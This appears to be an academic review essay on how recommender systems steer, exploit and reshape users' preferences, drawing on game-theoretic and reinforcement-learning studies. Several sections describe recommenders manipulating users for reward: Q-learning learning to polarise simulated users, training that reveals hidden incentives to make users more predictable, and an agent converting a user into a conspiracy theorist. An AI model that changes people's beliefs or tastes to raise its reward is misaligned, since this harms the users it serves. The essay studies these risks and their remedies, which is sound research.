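This kind of steering doesn't fit neatly into any of Burr and colleagues' four categories. The agent removes no options, and it doesn't mislead a user who knows what "recommended" means on this site. It isn't a trade, because the user is no better off than with no recommender. Frey and Ethayarajh treat the sender's rule as a nudge because it leaves options and payoffs unchanged, but this user has no biases or rules of thumb for a nudge to work on.

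*Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the agent's problem in general form. The agent chooses the probabilities $\varphi(a \mid s)$ of recommending action $a$ in state $s$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_{s} \mu_0(s) \sum_{a} \varphi(a \mid s)\, r^i(s,a)$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the prior probability of the state and $r^i$ is the agent's reward. It does so under an "obedience" constraint, which must hold for every action $a$ and every alternative $a'$:

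$$\sum_{s} \mu_0(s)\, \varphi(a \mid s)\, \big[r^j(s,a) - r^j(s,a')\big] \ge 0$$

Here $r^j$ is the user's payoff. The constraint means that a user who gets a recommendation can't do better by doing something else. In the example, it becomes $0.3 - 0.7q \ge 0$, so $q \le 3/7$, as before. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) explains that an optimal scheme never needs more signals than the user has actions, so the agent gains nothing by sending messages more detailed than a recommendation.

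The result relies on commitment. Software makes this fairly plausible, since the policy is already in the code when the visitor arrives, but visitors can rarely read the code and the company can change it. Without commitment, a recommendation is what economists call cheap talk, and users who learn from results will trust it less after each bad one. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) tests this in language-based trading games. For goods of value $v$ and price $c$, where a proportion $p$ are of high quality, the theory puts the highest share of bad goods that a seller can recommend at

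$$q^* = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{v}{c} - 1\right)\right\}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $v = 2$ and $c = 1$, this is 3/7. Recommending everything raised sales from 61% to 81% of the maximum in games where the theory predicts that buyers will tolerate it. This was about half the rise that perfectly rational buyers would produce. In games where the theory predicts that buyers will stop listening, sales fell by about 7 percentage points. In a later check without random assignment, sales also fell when the goods were only just good enough for recommending everything to work in theory. Sellers may therefore have less room to exaggerate than the formula implies.

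The basic model also assumes that the agent knows the user's payoffs. *No-Regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (2022) drops this assumption and has the agent learn them from how users respond. The agent's total loss from not knowing the payoffs at the start grows only with the logarithm of time, so it loses roughly as much between the 100th and 1,000th rounds as between the 10th and 100th. This result depends on all users having the same preferences, which makes learning much easier than on a real site.

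Frey and Ethayarajh extend the model to a different kind of receiver, AI agents that shop on people's behalf. They measured how much the text of each listing, in a set of more than six million from Etsy, helped a language model predict whether a shopping agent would select the item. After ChatGPT's release, this measure rose by over 40% of the maximum possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change in what they learned from the text. The data are observational, and a more predictable decision isn't necessarily more favourable to the seller. The finding is better evidence that listings have changed in ways that matter to machines than that sellers have learned to steer shopping agents.

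### A user in two minds

Real users, unlike the user in Bayesian persuasion, sometimes click against their own judgement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. A well-meaning host who judges by what people eat will refill it. In the paper's model, the platform likewise aims only to make users happy but can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from misreading them.

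The user sees one item after another and has two systems for deciding whether to go on. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead. The user's utility in the model is system 2's utility, which depends on four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
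- $q$, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item triggers system 1, so that the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item on average, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items. After that the user has had enough, but can't leave until an item fails to trigger system 1. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs the user $W$. Expected utility $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

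$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether the user visits. It anticipates both phases, and if $E[S]$ would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are 0.

Raising $p$ makes sessions longer and the user worse off. Suppose that $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

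| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

At 0.9, a visit would last 11 items and leave the user 5 worse off, so the user quits. Engagement triples and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people going "cold turkey", and prove that when only $p$ varies, the value that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly 0. The rational user in the persuasion example also ended up with 0, for much the same reason. In both models, only the user's ability to walk away limits the agent, so the agent maximises its reward by leaving the user indifferent between staying and leaving.

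Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because it may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 3 + 2p$, the user's utility climbs from 4 at $p = 0$ to 5 at $p = 0.5$. It then falls, reaching 0 at about $p = 0.88$, where engagement peaks. A platform that increased engagement by raising $p$ only to 0.5 would also make its users happier.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for users, the engagement-maximising content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. An example of the second case, which doesn't involve impulse, is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. But if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising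 utility. Kleinberg and colleagues liken such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

### What clicks reveal

Economists call the idea that choices show what people want "revealed preference", and trace it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Burr and colleagues identify it as one of the assumptions behind the mass collection of behavioural data, and they doubt it partly because of a 2012 experiment on news headlines. A program learned from the most-clicked stories at six news outlets what made an article appealing to each outlet's readers. It then ranked 33 outlets by the preferences it had inferred for BBC readers, and three tabloids, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun, ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues ask why BBC readers don't simply read the tabloids, and suggest that they may be clicking on what they can't resist.

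A less worrying explanation is that the program saw only titles and short descriptions, and someone may choose the BBC because they trust its reporting but still prefer a lively headline once there. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, system 2 chooses the site and system 1 may choose the story. The ranking can't show whether these readers regretted their clicks.

The model also shows why more data of the same kind might not help. A session consists of two waiting times, one governed by $q$ and the other by $p$, so swapping the two values does not change the distribution of session lengths. With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$, sessions average 5 items and the user's utility is 1. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, sessions also average 5 items, but the utility is 7. The user keeps coming back in both cases, and a platform couldn't tell them apart even with a billion session lengths.

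To tell them apart, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted 2 items and watched 5, the extra 3 must equal $p/(1-p)$, so $p$ is 0.75. A platform could also run a small satisfaction survey and compare the answers with session lengths. If $q$ exceeds $p$, satisfaction rises with length, at least among long sessions; if $p$ exceeds $q$, it eventually falls. The survey needs far less data than ranking every item by what users say they want, an approach researchers have tried in field experiments, but it assumes that people can report their satisfaction reasonably well.

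Behaviour can be a poor guide to welfare even when nobody is impulsive. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations for job seekers with the French public employment service. In their model, people apply for a job whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost of applying, so an application shows that the benefit exceeded the cost but not by how much. Suppose a person is equally likely to apply for two jobs, one because it is very attractive and the other because they would probably get it. If their chance of being hired is ten times higher for the second job, seeing that vacancy is worth ten times as much to them.

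A system that ranks jobs by predicted applications would treat the two as equal. Yet Bied and colleagues estimate from two randomised experiments that such a system comes close to the best possible ranking, and they call the remaining gap "quantitatively modest". Applying for a job takes time and thought, so revealed preference probably works better here than in a feed that starts the next video by itself, which is much more like the bowl of chips.

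### Agents that are unsure what the user wants

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others, describes a game between a person and a machine. The two share a single reward, the person's, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour, which gives the person a reason to act in ways that teach the machine.

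"Inverse reward design", from 2017, deals with rewards that designers have specified badly. Burr and colleagues describe the method as making the agent less certain of the true reward, especially in unfamiliar settings. A recommender built this way would treat clicks as evidence of what users value rather than as the goal. If a new type of video seemed likely to get a huge number of clicks, the recommender would be cautious about it, because its evidence of what users value came from other types of video.

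Burr and colleagues find the proposal interesting but doubt that uncertainty is enough. People use more than one system to make decisions, and it is unclear which one the agent would align with. The swapped values of $p$ and $q$ illustrate their point. An agent that initially assigns the two cases equal probability will still do so after observing any number of sessions. Its uncertainty keeps it from being confidently wrong but doesn't help it decide whether to offer another video. Uncertainty is more useful if the agent can reduce it, for example by asking the user.

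Burr and colleagues add that a user may not have a "real goal or intention". Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that system 2's preferences are the real ones, so satisfying an impulse does not in itself add to the user's utility. That seems right for someone who wishes they had gone to bed, but it is less convincing for someone who plans worthy evenings and enjoys the unplanned ones more. No record of either person's behaviour could settle which preferences should count.

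### Users who train the agent

Someone might scroll past a cat video they would enjoy because they don't want a feed full of cats. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) uses this example to define a strategic user as one who chooses with later recommendations in mind. Such a user may click less on things they like, or more on things they want the agent to think they like. According to Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), Andreas Haupt, Chara Podimata and Hadfield-Menell modelled this behaviour and found that strategic users tend to exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes. Shirali adds that experiments support this.

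Strategic behaviour makes clicks harder to interpret because users may ignore things they want, in addition to impulsively clicking on things they don't. An agent that treats an ignored video as a sign of indifference may be wrong about the user's tastes but right about what to show next. In a simple model from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on a few comedies they enjoy because those clicks would make later recommendations worse. Both the user and the platform do better than when the user clicks on everything they like.

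Shirali combines strategic behaviour with the two systems. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises total engagement, so it does better by showing a tempting item that holds people for longer, even to users who would get more from a different one. System 2 can refuse the tempting item to signal what the user really wants, but then the user misses out on that item.

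How far ahead must the user look for this to pay off? Suppose that the tempting item is worth 9 to the user and the better one 10, and that so many other users love the tempting item that the algorithm shows it by default. Refusing it once costs 9. If this is enough to make the algorithm switch, the user gains 1 on every later occasion, so they break even after nine more items and have to plan over more than ten in total. In general, if the items are worth $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the user's horizon must exceed

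$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

Users with shorter horizons accept the tempting item every time. Although they are the leaders in this game, meaning that the algorithm responds to their strategy, they do what maximises its reward.

A small button for showing disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying, provided the algorithm uses the signal. Users who love the tempting item have no reason to press the button, so a press is informative. Users who do press it can still engage with the item some of the time. If the tempting item holds people twice as long as the better one and a user loses 0.5 by pressing the button, the user can engage with the tempting item almost half the time. The user then gives up about $4.5 + 0.5 = 5$ to send the signal instead of 9, and the required horizon falls from ten items to six.

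Some users also try to influence what the agent shows other people. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for this reason. Activists, for instance, boost posts that they believe the platform is suppressing. But 100 people recruited online are weak evidence of how common this is, and *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) starts from the opposite expectation, that most users simply pick what they like best from what they are shown.

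### Where the models conflict

The models differ in who moves first. In Bayesian persuasion, the agent commits to a policy and captures all the value of its information. In Shirali's model, the users commit and the algorithm adapts to them. If the order in the persuasion example were reversed, and the user could commit to clicking only if recommendations were at least 90% reliable, the agent would recommend only 1 in 21 of the unsuitable items. Clicks would fall from 60% to 33%, and the user's expected gain would rise from 0 to about 0.27, close to what full honesty would bring.

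Either the user or the agent can realistically move first. A company fixes its ranking rule before anyone visits, but the agent also learns from users' settled habits, which work like a commitment. Shirali defends the assumption that users move first by citing the large amount of data platforms have for inferring users' strategies. For a single user, though, the commitment is hard to keep. Someone who has resolved to ignore unreliable recommendations and then sees one with a 60% chance of being good would gain, on average, by clicking on it.

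The models also differ in what the user must know. The persuaded user must know the agent's policy. Kleinberg and colleagues' user only needs a fair idea of whether a visit will be worth it overall, which is much more plausible. A strategic user acts on beliefs about the algorithm that may be wrong. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* points out that two people with the same tastes may behave differently because they have different beliefs about how the algorithm works. Someone who wrongly believes that it ignores viewing time might avoid clicking "like" on cat videos but still watch every one to the end. All these models hold tastes fixed, so they leave out agents that change what users want.

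Most of these models also deal with one agent and one user, or with many users who never compete. In Shirali's model, users with opposite tastes do interfere with each other, because the majority's habits determine what the algorithm shows by default and the minority has to work harder to change it. The conflict is more direct in a ride-sharing app, which serves a driver and a passenger who each want the better deal. Burr and colleagues conclude that aligning the agent with its user can't work here because the agent has to favour one at the other's expense.

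That is true of the fare but not of the whole interaction. Suppose the passenger would pay up to £20 and the driver would accept £12 or more. Both gain from any fare in between, so both want the app to match them. The fare only divides the £8 of benefit between them. An agent told to maximise their combined gain would arrange the ride but have no reason to prefer one fare to another, since $(20 - f) + (f - 12) = 8$ for any fare $f$. Even perfect knowledge of what each side wants wouldn't settle how to divide the £8, so somebody has to decide what is fair. If nobody does, and the company's reward is a percentage of the fare, the agent will push the fare towards £20.

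## Feedback loops and agents that change what users want

The game models hold a user's tastes fixed, but people learn from what they watch and read. After a week of cycling videos, a viewer may like cycling more or be sick of it. Even an agent rewarded only for the next click can cause such changes because, as Burr and colleagues point out, each item it offers is both information and a reward. The information can change the user's beliefs about the world, and the reward can change what they look for next time.

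The importance of a small change depends on whether later rounds amplify or shrink it. Suppose a user's interest in a topic is 1 unit above its usual level, and each round of recommendation and response multiplies this deviation by 1.1. After 20 rounds it is $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$. If each round multiplies it by 0.9 instead, it shrinks to $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the first deviation ends up about 55 times as large as the second. After one round, they are 1.1 and 0.9, a difference that a short experiment could easily miss.

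Burr and colleagues describe two ways a feedback loop might amplify its effects. In the first, the range of news a reader sees narrows. A reader's politics influence which articles they choose, the recommender offers more of the same, and the reader's beliefs adjust to the new selection, which may be slightly more extreme. Those changed beliefs then influence what the reader clicks next. Beliefs might adjust because people treat the selection as a fair sample, so someone who sees ten articles on one side and none on the other may conclude that most people agree with the ten. People also judge a claim partly by whether it fits what they already believe and whether others seem to believe it. As the feed narrows, more of its claims will fit the reader's beliefs and appear to be widely shared.

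The other loop works through reward. A user enjoys a certain type of video and comes back for more, and the recommender learns from their visits how to please them. Burr and colleagues borrow the idea of a "failure mode" from the neuroscientist A. David Redish. Heroin, for example, acts directly on brain receptors that evolved to register things of value, so it produces euphoria when nothing valuable has happened. Burr and colleagues ask whether personalised, unpredictable rewards could exploit a similar weakness. Pulling down a phone screen to refresh it only sometimes reveals a notification, much as a slot machine only sometimes pays out.

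Both stories are plausible, but neither establishes how large the multiplier is. People also get bored, talk to friends who disagree and run out of time, all of which weaken the loop. Field experiments can measure whether feeds form habits, and browsing records provide evidence about polarisation. A model can show what would have to be true of users for the loop to keep amplifying their interests.

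### When interests run away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in item $a$ at round $t$ as a number $\mu_t(a)$, positive if the user likes the item and negative if they dislike it. Interest is "degenerate" if its distance from its starting value grows without limit. The degeneracy is weak if the distance eventually passes any given bound but may shrink again afterward, and strong if it eventually stays above any given bound.

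To see what the user contributes, Jiang and colleagues take the recommender's choices away and show the same item for ever. In the simplest version, with no randomness, interest follows

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Here $k$ is how strongly present interest feeds into the next change, and $b$ is a constant push. Unless $k$ is 0, interest has a resting level, $-b/k$, where it doesn't change, and each round multiplies the distance from that level by $1+k$. The multipliers 1.1 and 0.9 correspond to $k = 0.1$ and $k = -0.1$. Any positive $k$ moves interest further and further from the resting level unless it starts exactly there, and any $k$ between −2 and 0 brings it back. Below −2, each correction overshoots the resting level and leaves interest further away than before. For example, a multiplier of −1.1 turns a deviation of 1 into −1.1, then 1.21, then about −1.33, so the user swings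 between enthusiasm and disgust, each stronger than the last.

Real responses are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also let chance affect each step. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy then requires only that there be some threshold where interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above the threshold, and some chance of falling when it is at or below it. Weak degeneracy isn't very alarming here, because this condition is so easy to satisfy. A user with a multiplier of 0.9 whose interest also changes by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution meets it, so over infinite time some run of random changes will carry interest past any bound, even though it soon falls back.

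Strong degeneracy is more worrying and requires stronger conditions. No single change in interest may exceed some fixed size. Once interest is high enough, it must rise on average by at least some fixed amount per round, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by at least that amount. Liking and dislike must both keep reinforcing themselves, however extreme they become. The theorem assumes this, so it doesn't apply to a person who tires of a subject after the hundredth video.

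Jiang and colleagues then add recommenders back and simulate a user for whom many interests reinforce themselves. Each round, the user sees 5 of 100 items and clicks on each with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where $\mu$ is the user's interest in that item. This probability is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. Each item has its own step size between −0.01 and 0.01. A click adds the step to the user's interest and not clicking subtracts it, so the loop amplifies if the step is positive and damps if it is negative. Even with steps this small, if an item with a step of 0.01 starts at an interest of 1 and follows its average path, the click probability passes 99% after about 450 showings.

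Over 5,000 rounds, the user's interests changed fastest under a recommender that knew each item's step size and showed the items with the largest step sizes. The next fastest was a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five items the user was most interested in. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn from clicks, changed the user's interests more slowly, and random selection changed them most slowly. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

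Better prediction therefore made the narrowing worse, although the industry treats prediction errors as the problem to fix. Adding a little noise to the recommender with exact knowledge sped up the change, because the recommender then happened to show items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

The best remedy in the simulation was to keep exploring and adding new items, since an interest can't grow forever if the item behind it appears only a limited number of times. The random recommender and one of the bandit algorithms stopped driving interests outward when the catalogue grew with the square root of time. The other bandit algorithm needed a catalogue that grew in proportion to time, and the two recommenders with exact knowledge didn't stop at any growth rate tested. Even a rapidly growing catalogue may not help much on a real site, because interests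 often attach to categories. A user's interest in a conspiracy theory, for example, could keep growing even if every video about it were new.

*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that Jiang and colleagues' model treats users and items as independent of each other, although collaborative filtering works by linking them. Jiang and colleagues also list this as a limitation. If users and items were linked, growing interest in one item could spread to similar ones, and one user's clicks would change what others see. The model can't be used to determine whether these effects would speed up or slow the narrowing.

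### Changing users by accident and for gain

The recommender that shows a user's five strongest interests takes no account of the future. Those interests grow because it keeps showing them, but it would choose the same items if they didn't grow. The recommender that picks items by step size earns more clicks in the long run because it changes the user. Both narrow the user's interests, but only the second would lose reward if those interests could no longer be changed.

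An invented example shows when changing people pays. Ordinary news gets 0.3 clicks per round from a certain reader. Divisive news gets only 0.1 for the first five rounds, but by then it has made the reader so partisan that it gets 0.5 per round afterwards. An agent rewarded only for the next click never shows divisive news. An agent that maximises total clicks over $H$ rounds compares $0.3H$ with

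$$5 \times 0.1 + 0.5\,(H-5) = 0.5H - 2$$

and shows divisive news as soon as $H$ exceeds 10. The early losses are an investment in a reader who is easier to please.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this "user tampering". They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward over a sequence of actions. Facebook and other platforms had begun to use it for recommendations. The paper analyses user tampering with a causal diagram. The obvious diagram, which connects the recommendation to the user's recorded behaviour and that behaviour to the reward, omits the user's opinions. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs.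 The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next.

The user's opinions, which are outside the records, therefore affect clicks. Once the diagram includes them, a path runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, and from there to later clicks and reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the records would easily remove this path. An agent can exploit it without any representation of opinions, just by learning that certain early recommendations tend to come before a run of clicks.

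Their simulation tests whether a standard algorithm, Q-learning, would learn this. Q-learning estimates from experience how much long-run reward each action brings in each situation. When it recommended political content to simulated users, it consistently learned to polarise them early and then serve them content that matched their new views. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by this work, explains that the simulation relied on users moving further towards their own side when they saw opposing views. A 2018 experiment on social media users had found such an effect, but Burr and colleagues describe the size of this "backfire effect" as contentious. The simulation is good evidence that Q-learning will exploit a weakness of this kind if users have one, but it doesn't show that real users do, because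 the experimenters built the weakness into the simulated ones.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why training agents only on the next click is harder than it sounds. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable. Suppose half of a site's users are 90% predictable and half are 60% predictable, for an average of 75%. If the site drives away the second half, accuracy rises to 90% even though the recommender has learned nothing. The recommender could also change the tastes of the users who stay. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour.

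They call an incentive to cause such a shift revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't.

They built a very small test to detect the difference. A program has to predict two random numbers, both averaging 0, so the right answer is 0 for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that guesses 0 for both has an average squared error of 2 per round. A program that always guesses just over 0.5 for one number has an error of about 1.25 from the second round on, all of it from that number.

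Ordinary training doesn't find the trick, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the present round, and the trick raises that error by 0.25. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning programs. Several copies learn side by side, and at intervals the tuning process replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered versions of the best fifth. A copy that uses the trick scores better by the end of an interval, so the process makes more copies of it. With this change, programs often failed the test, even though their measure of success was the same as before.

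The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender. The simulation had drift in users' interests built in, so drift alone proves nothing, but population-based training made it earlier, faster and larger. It also changed the user base more for the same level of performance.

Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for three months and keep the one with the most clicks. Each version may be optimised only for the next click, but the company's choice still favours the one that has left its users most willing to click by the end of the three months, even if nobody at the company realises this.

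### Forecasting and penalising changes in preferences

Before releasing a recommender, a company could try to predict how it would change users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to forecast these changes from existing records and a way to train recommenders not to cause the suspicious ones. They tested both only on simulated users, because they needed to check the forecasts against true preferences, which can't be observed directly in real users.

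In their model, a user's preferences at time $t$ are a vector $u_t$, an item is a vector $x$, and the item's value to the user is the product $u_t^T x$. If both are arrows of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. An item pointing the same way as the user's preferences is worth 1, one at right angles is worth 0, and one pointing the opposite way is worth −1. The recommender presents a list $s_t$, and the user chooses from it with probability

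$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^T u_t}$$

The first factor is how common that type of item is in the list. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks what they prefer. Given two equally common items worth 0.5 and 0, a user with $\beta = 1$ chooses the better one about 62% of the time, and a user with $\beta = 4$ about 88% of the time.

The simulated user's preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. The user predicts what future lists will contain from past ones, and drifts towards preferences that such lists would satisfy. Attachment to current preferences slows the drift. Someone who moves to a town where the only clubs play jazz might come to like jazz in roughly the same way.

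The experimenters gave the recommender an incentive to exploit this. They started users with preferences around a bearing of 130° and made $\beta$ depend on the bearing, with local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. More predictable users yield more engagement, so moving users towards a peak increases it.

The forecasting part uses a neural network that is given only the past lists and users' choices from them, which a real company would also have. The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and the choice formula turns these into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the real ones. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the program has the recommender pick a list, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats.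 The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation based on full knowledge of how preferences change. It also worked when the choice formula was somewhat wrong.

Carroll and colleagues take an indirect approach to the question of which preference changes are bad. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and treat large departures from these as suspect. In one safe shift, the user simply keeps their initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is a "natural" shift, which is how preferences would develop without the recommender's influence. The ideal reference for this would be a user who could see and take in everything on offer. Since no such user exists, the experiment substitutes a user who gets random lists, with preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$.

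The penalised recommender then maximises the sum over time of three equally weighted values of the chosen item:

$$u_t^T x_t + u_0^T x_t + (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^T x_t$$

An item earns the full reward only if it suits the user's current tastes, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if shown random lists. Changing a user's tastes earns reward on the first term but loses it on the other two.

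In the cleanest comparison, the experimenters trained and scored the recommenders with direct access to the simulated users and their true preferences. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximised reward at the next step only, while "long-run" recommenders maximised it over the whole sequence.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
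|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users' preferences far from where they began and concentrating them in one small region. When judged by users' original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less strongly. The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05.

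The rise in the combined score is not very impressive, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The comparison is more informative about engagement, which fell by nearly 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

A more useful result came from training the recommenders on the network's imitation of users, as a real company would have to. Scored against users' true preferences, the penalised recommender still reached 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure, though it still ranked the two correctly. A company would have chosen the better design here by comparing such estimates, but they could have badly misled it about whether a single design was safe enough.

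The "natural" baseline also has a problem, because random lists influence users too. In the simulation, they moved users in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. People would not necessarily choose the effects of a random feed. Carroll and colleagues present the baseline as a rough approximation. They also acknowledge that real people's preferences may depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users lack, and that they designed the setting so that a long-run recommender would manipulate.

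### Which version of the user should count

The penalty gives equal weight to three versions of the same person, and someone could reasonably ask why it uses these three. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) take up that question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function, $R_\theta$, depends on a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which the agent's actions can change. This state covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

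Their main example is Bob, whom an agent can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. If he became one, he would always want to see them, even if he were to stop believing. Each exposure is worth −100 to the present Bob and 100 to the converted one. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that doing nothing is worth 0 to both and that the agent has three rounds. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they count:

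| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Worth of three exposures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | converts him |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 300 | converts him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | −300 | leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the agent | −300 | leaves him alone |
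| Short-sighted reward | Bob now, one round at a time | −100 on the first | leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each moment, but the agent may not alter his development | forbidden | leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | whichever Bob the designers choose | −300 or 300 | depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | every Bob he could become | −300 and 300 | leaves him alone |

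A recommender trained on long-run engagement is closest to the first row, because users make each click according to their preferences at that moment. Common ways of training chatbots on people's ratings resemble the second row, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Most of the objectives protect Bob in this case but fail in others. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent starts, maximising initial reward means showing him conspiracy theories for ever. If he stopped believing them, the agent would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

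Serving a person's initial preferences can also harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it. An agent that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, a loss of 10 in every later round by his own new standards. Since Derek wouldn't become a poet without the agent, his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, and an agent that serves them does the same thing.

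Requiring that every version of the person prefer the agent's policy to inaction avoids these outcomes, but often only inaction meets that requirement. An agent meant to change people, such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot, fails it if even one version of themselves the user could become would prefer inaction.

The deepest difficulty is that Bob's rewards alone don't determine what the agent should do. The rewards could be exactly the same if the agent taught him to enjoy difficult music instead of conspiracy theories. He would dread the lessons now and treasure them later. Many people would want the agent to go ahead, and would trust the later Bob because he has learned something. An objective defined only on the rewards has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Distinguishing them requires a view on which ways of changing a person are legitimate. Carroll and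 colleagues suspect that there is no definitive notion of the best policy here, though they take some comfort in the way people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

### Remedies and what they cost

Short-sighted training is the simplest remedy. An agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to accept less reward now to make the user more compliant later, so in the news example it never shows the divisive items. The 2024 paper proves a partial converse for a simple class of cases in which one action permanently changes the person. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, an agent maximising real-time reward will make the change once its horizon is long enough.

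Shortening the horizon can also create problems. Clickbait raises engagement today but destroys trust by next month, so only an agent that takes next month into account has a reason to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. If divisive news got 0.35 clicks per round from the start, the short-sighted agent would show it every time, however the news affected the reader afterwards. Krueger and colleagues' results also suggest that an agent may not be as short-sighted as its designers think. They tried to enforce short-sightedness by "context swapping", which rotates learners among separate groups of users so that no learner stays with one group long enough to benefit from changes it caused. This worked in their small tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

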